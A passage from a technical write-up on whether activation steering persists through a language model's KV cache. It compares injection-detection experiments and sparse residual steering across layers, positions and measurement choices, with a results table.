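Experiments on whether models can detect steering provide cleaner evidence about the cache, because some of them stop the steering before asking the model about it. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described at the start, a vector added during a fixed first exchange changed the answer to a later question. Random noise of the same size barely changed the probability of "yes", so the effect needed a meaningful direction. The effect was also mostly absent from other questions. Answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that often mislead the model.

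The cache also held information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the right one, so steering could not succeed just by making a concept's name more likely. With the best prompt, the model's states at layer 62 of 64 indicated "programming" in 99.9% of the trials that injected it, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Some of this success reflects a bias toward "programming", which the states indicated in 43% of all trials with another prompt, regardless of the injected concept.

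Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. Accuracy here is the average of the detection rate with an injection and the correct-denial rate without one, so guessing gives 50%. With a question about an injected thought and no document in the prompt, accuracy was 50.1%. With a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, it was 68%, and adding meaningless filler text raised it to 84%. The filler may have helped because it was part of the steered first message and so added steered positions. But the number of steered positions cannot be the whole explanation, because the same filler had only a minor effect with the question about an injected thought.

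The signal was much stronger inside the model than in its output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the states at intermediate layers into word probabilities with the matrix the model normally applies after its last layer. The probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58–62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A cached signal can therefore reach a later token but almost disappear before it affects the next word.

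*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) compared two steering schedules on Qwen3-235B, a model with 94 layers. Both began shortly before the question about an injected thought, but one stopped at the end of the user's message and the other continued through the response. The model reported an injection about equally often under both schedules, so the changes already in the KV cache were enough for detection. Stopping early made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the injected concept when the injection was at layers 20–40, but at layers 50–90 it made the model mention the concept much less often.

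This supports the earlier inference that injections at lower layers leave a more useful trace in the cache, while those at higher layers need to be repeated. Timing may also contribute to the difference. When steering continued throughout, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response, while correct guesses appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

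Lederman and Mahowald caution that information about a concept can persist in the cache without the model recognising it as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. For the question of how long steering lasts, the effect counts as carried by the cache whether or not the model recognises the injection.

### Why sparse residual steering left so little in the cache

These results seem to conflict with Vitenko's finding that steered paragraph breaks barely changed later tokens. The table compares Vitenko's test with three of the experiments above.

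| Experiment | Cached layers changed | Positions changed | What was scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko | Top 8 of 28 | Paragraph breaks, about 1% of tokens | All other tokens in fixed answers | Median probability ratio of 1.00 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Roughly the upper two thirds | The whole first exchange | The answer to a question about the injection | "Yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9% |
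| Belitsky and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge | All | The last prompt token | Freely written answers | Length rose from 190 to 301 tokens |
| Pustovit, Qwen3 8B | Middle third, values only | The stored prefix | Freely written code | Score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 |

The injection layer may well explain the difference. Vitenko injected at layer 20, so only the cache entries in layers 21–28 changed. These are all in the top third of the model, where Pustovit's value edits had practically no effect. An injection at layer 8 would also have changed the entries in the middle layers.

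A low coefficient is a less likely cause. Vitenko added a vector as long as the state. If the two were at right angles, the vector made up 71% of the state's length after rescaling, so a larger coefficient could have increased that share by a factor of at most 1.4. A direct value edit avoids this limit because it comes after the rescaling. The value coefficients of 4 to 10 may therefore have changed the stored values more than any residual injection at that position could.

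The number of steered positions explains the contrast with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues better than the contrast with Belitsky and colleagues. A single edited token in a 100-token prompt makes up 0.25% of the context after 300 response tokens, less than the 1% in the test on paragraph breaks. But some tokens attract more attention than others. Belitsky and colleagues edited the token just before the response, where they believe the model gathers information about the prompt, and found that edits usually worked best at the token the vectors came from.

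The choice of measurement may matter just as much. Vitenko averaged over nearly two million tokens, most of them ordinary calculation steps that had little to do with self-doubt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured one answer to a question about the injection itself, and even there the effect almost disappeared without the explanatory document. In the experiments with freely written answers, a change in the first few words can lead to a large effect. The edited caches from those experiments might also give a median ratio close to 1.00 if measured over a fixed text.

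Repeating the fixed-text test with the injection at layer 8 would help distinguish between these explanations. If the cache changed the opening words of a paragraph but not the calculations in between, both the layer and the relevance of the later token would matter. If it still changed neither, the small number of steered positions would become the more likely cause.
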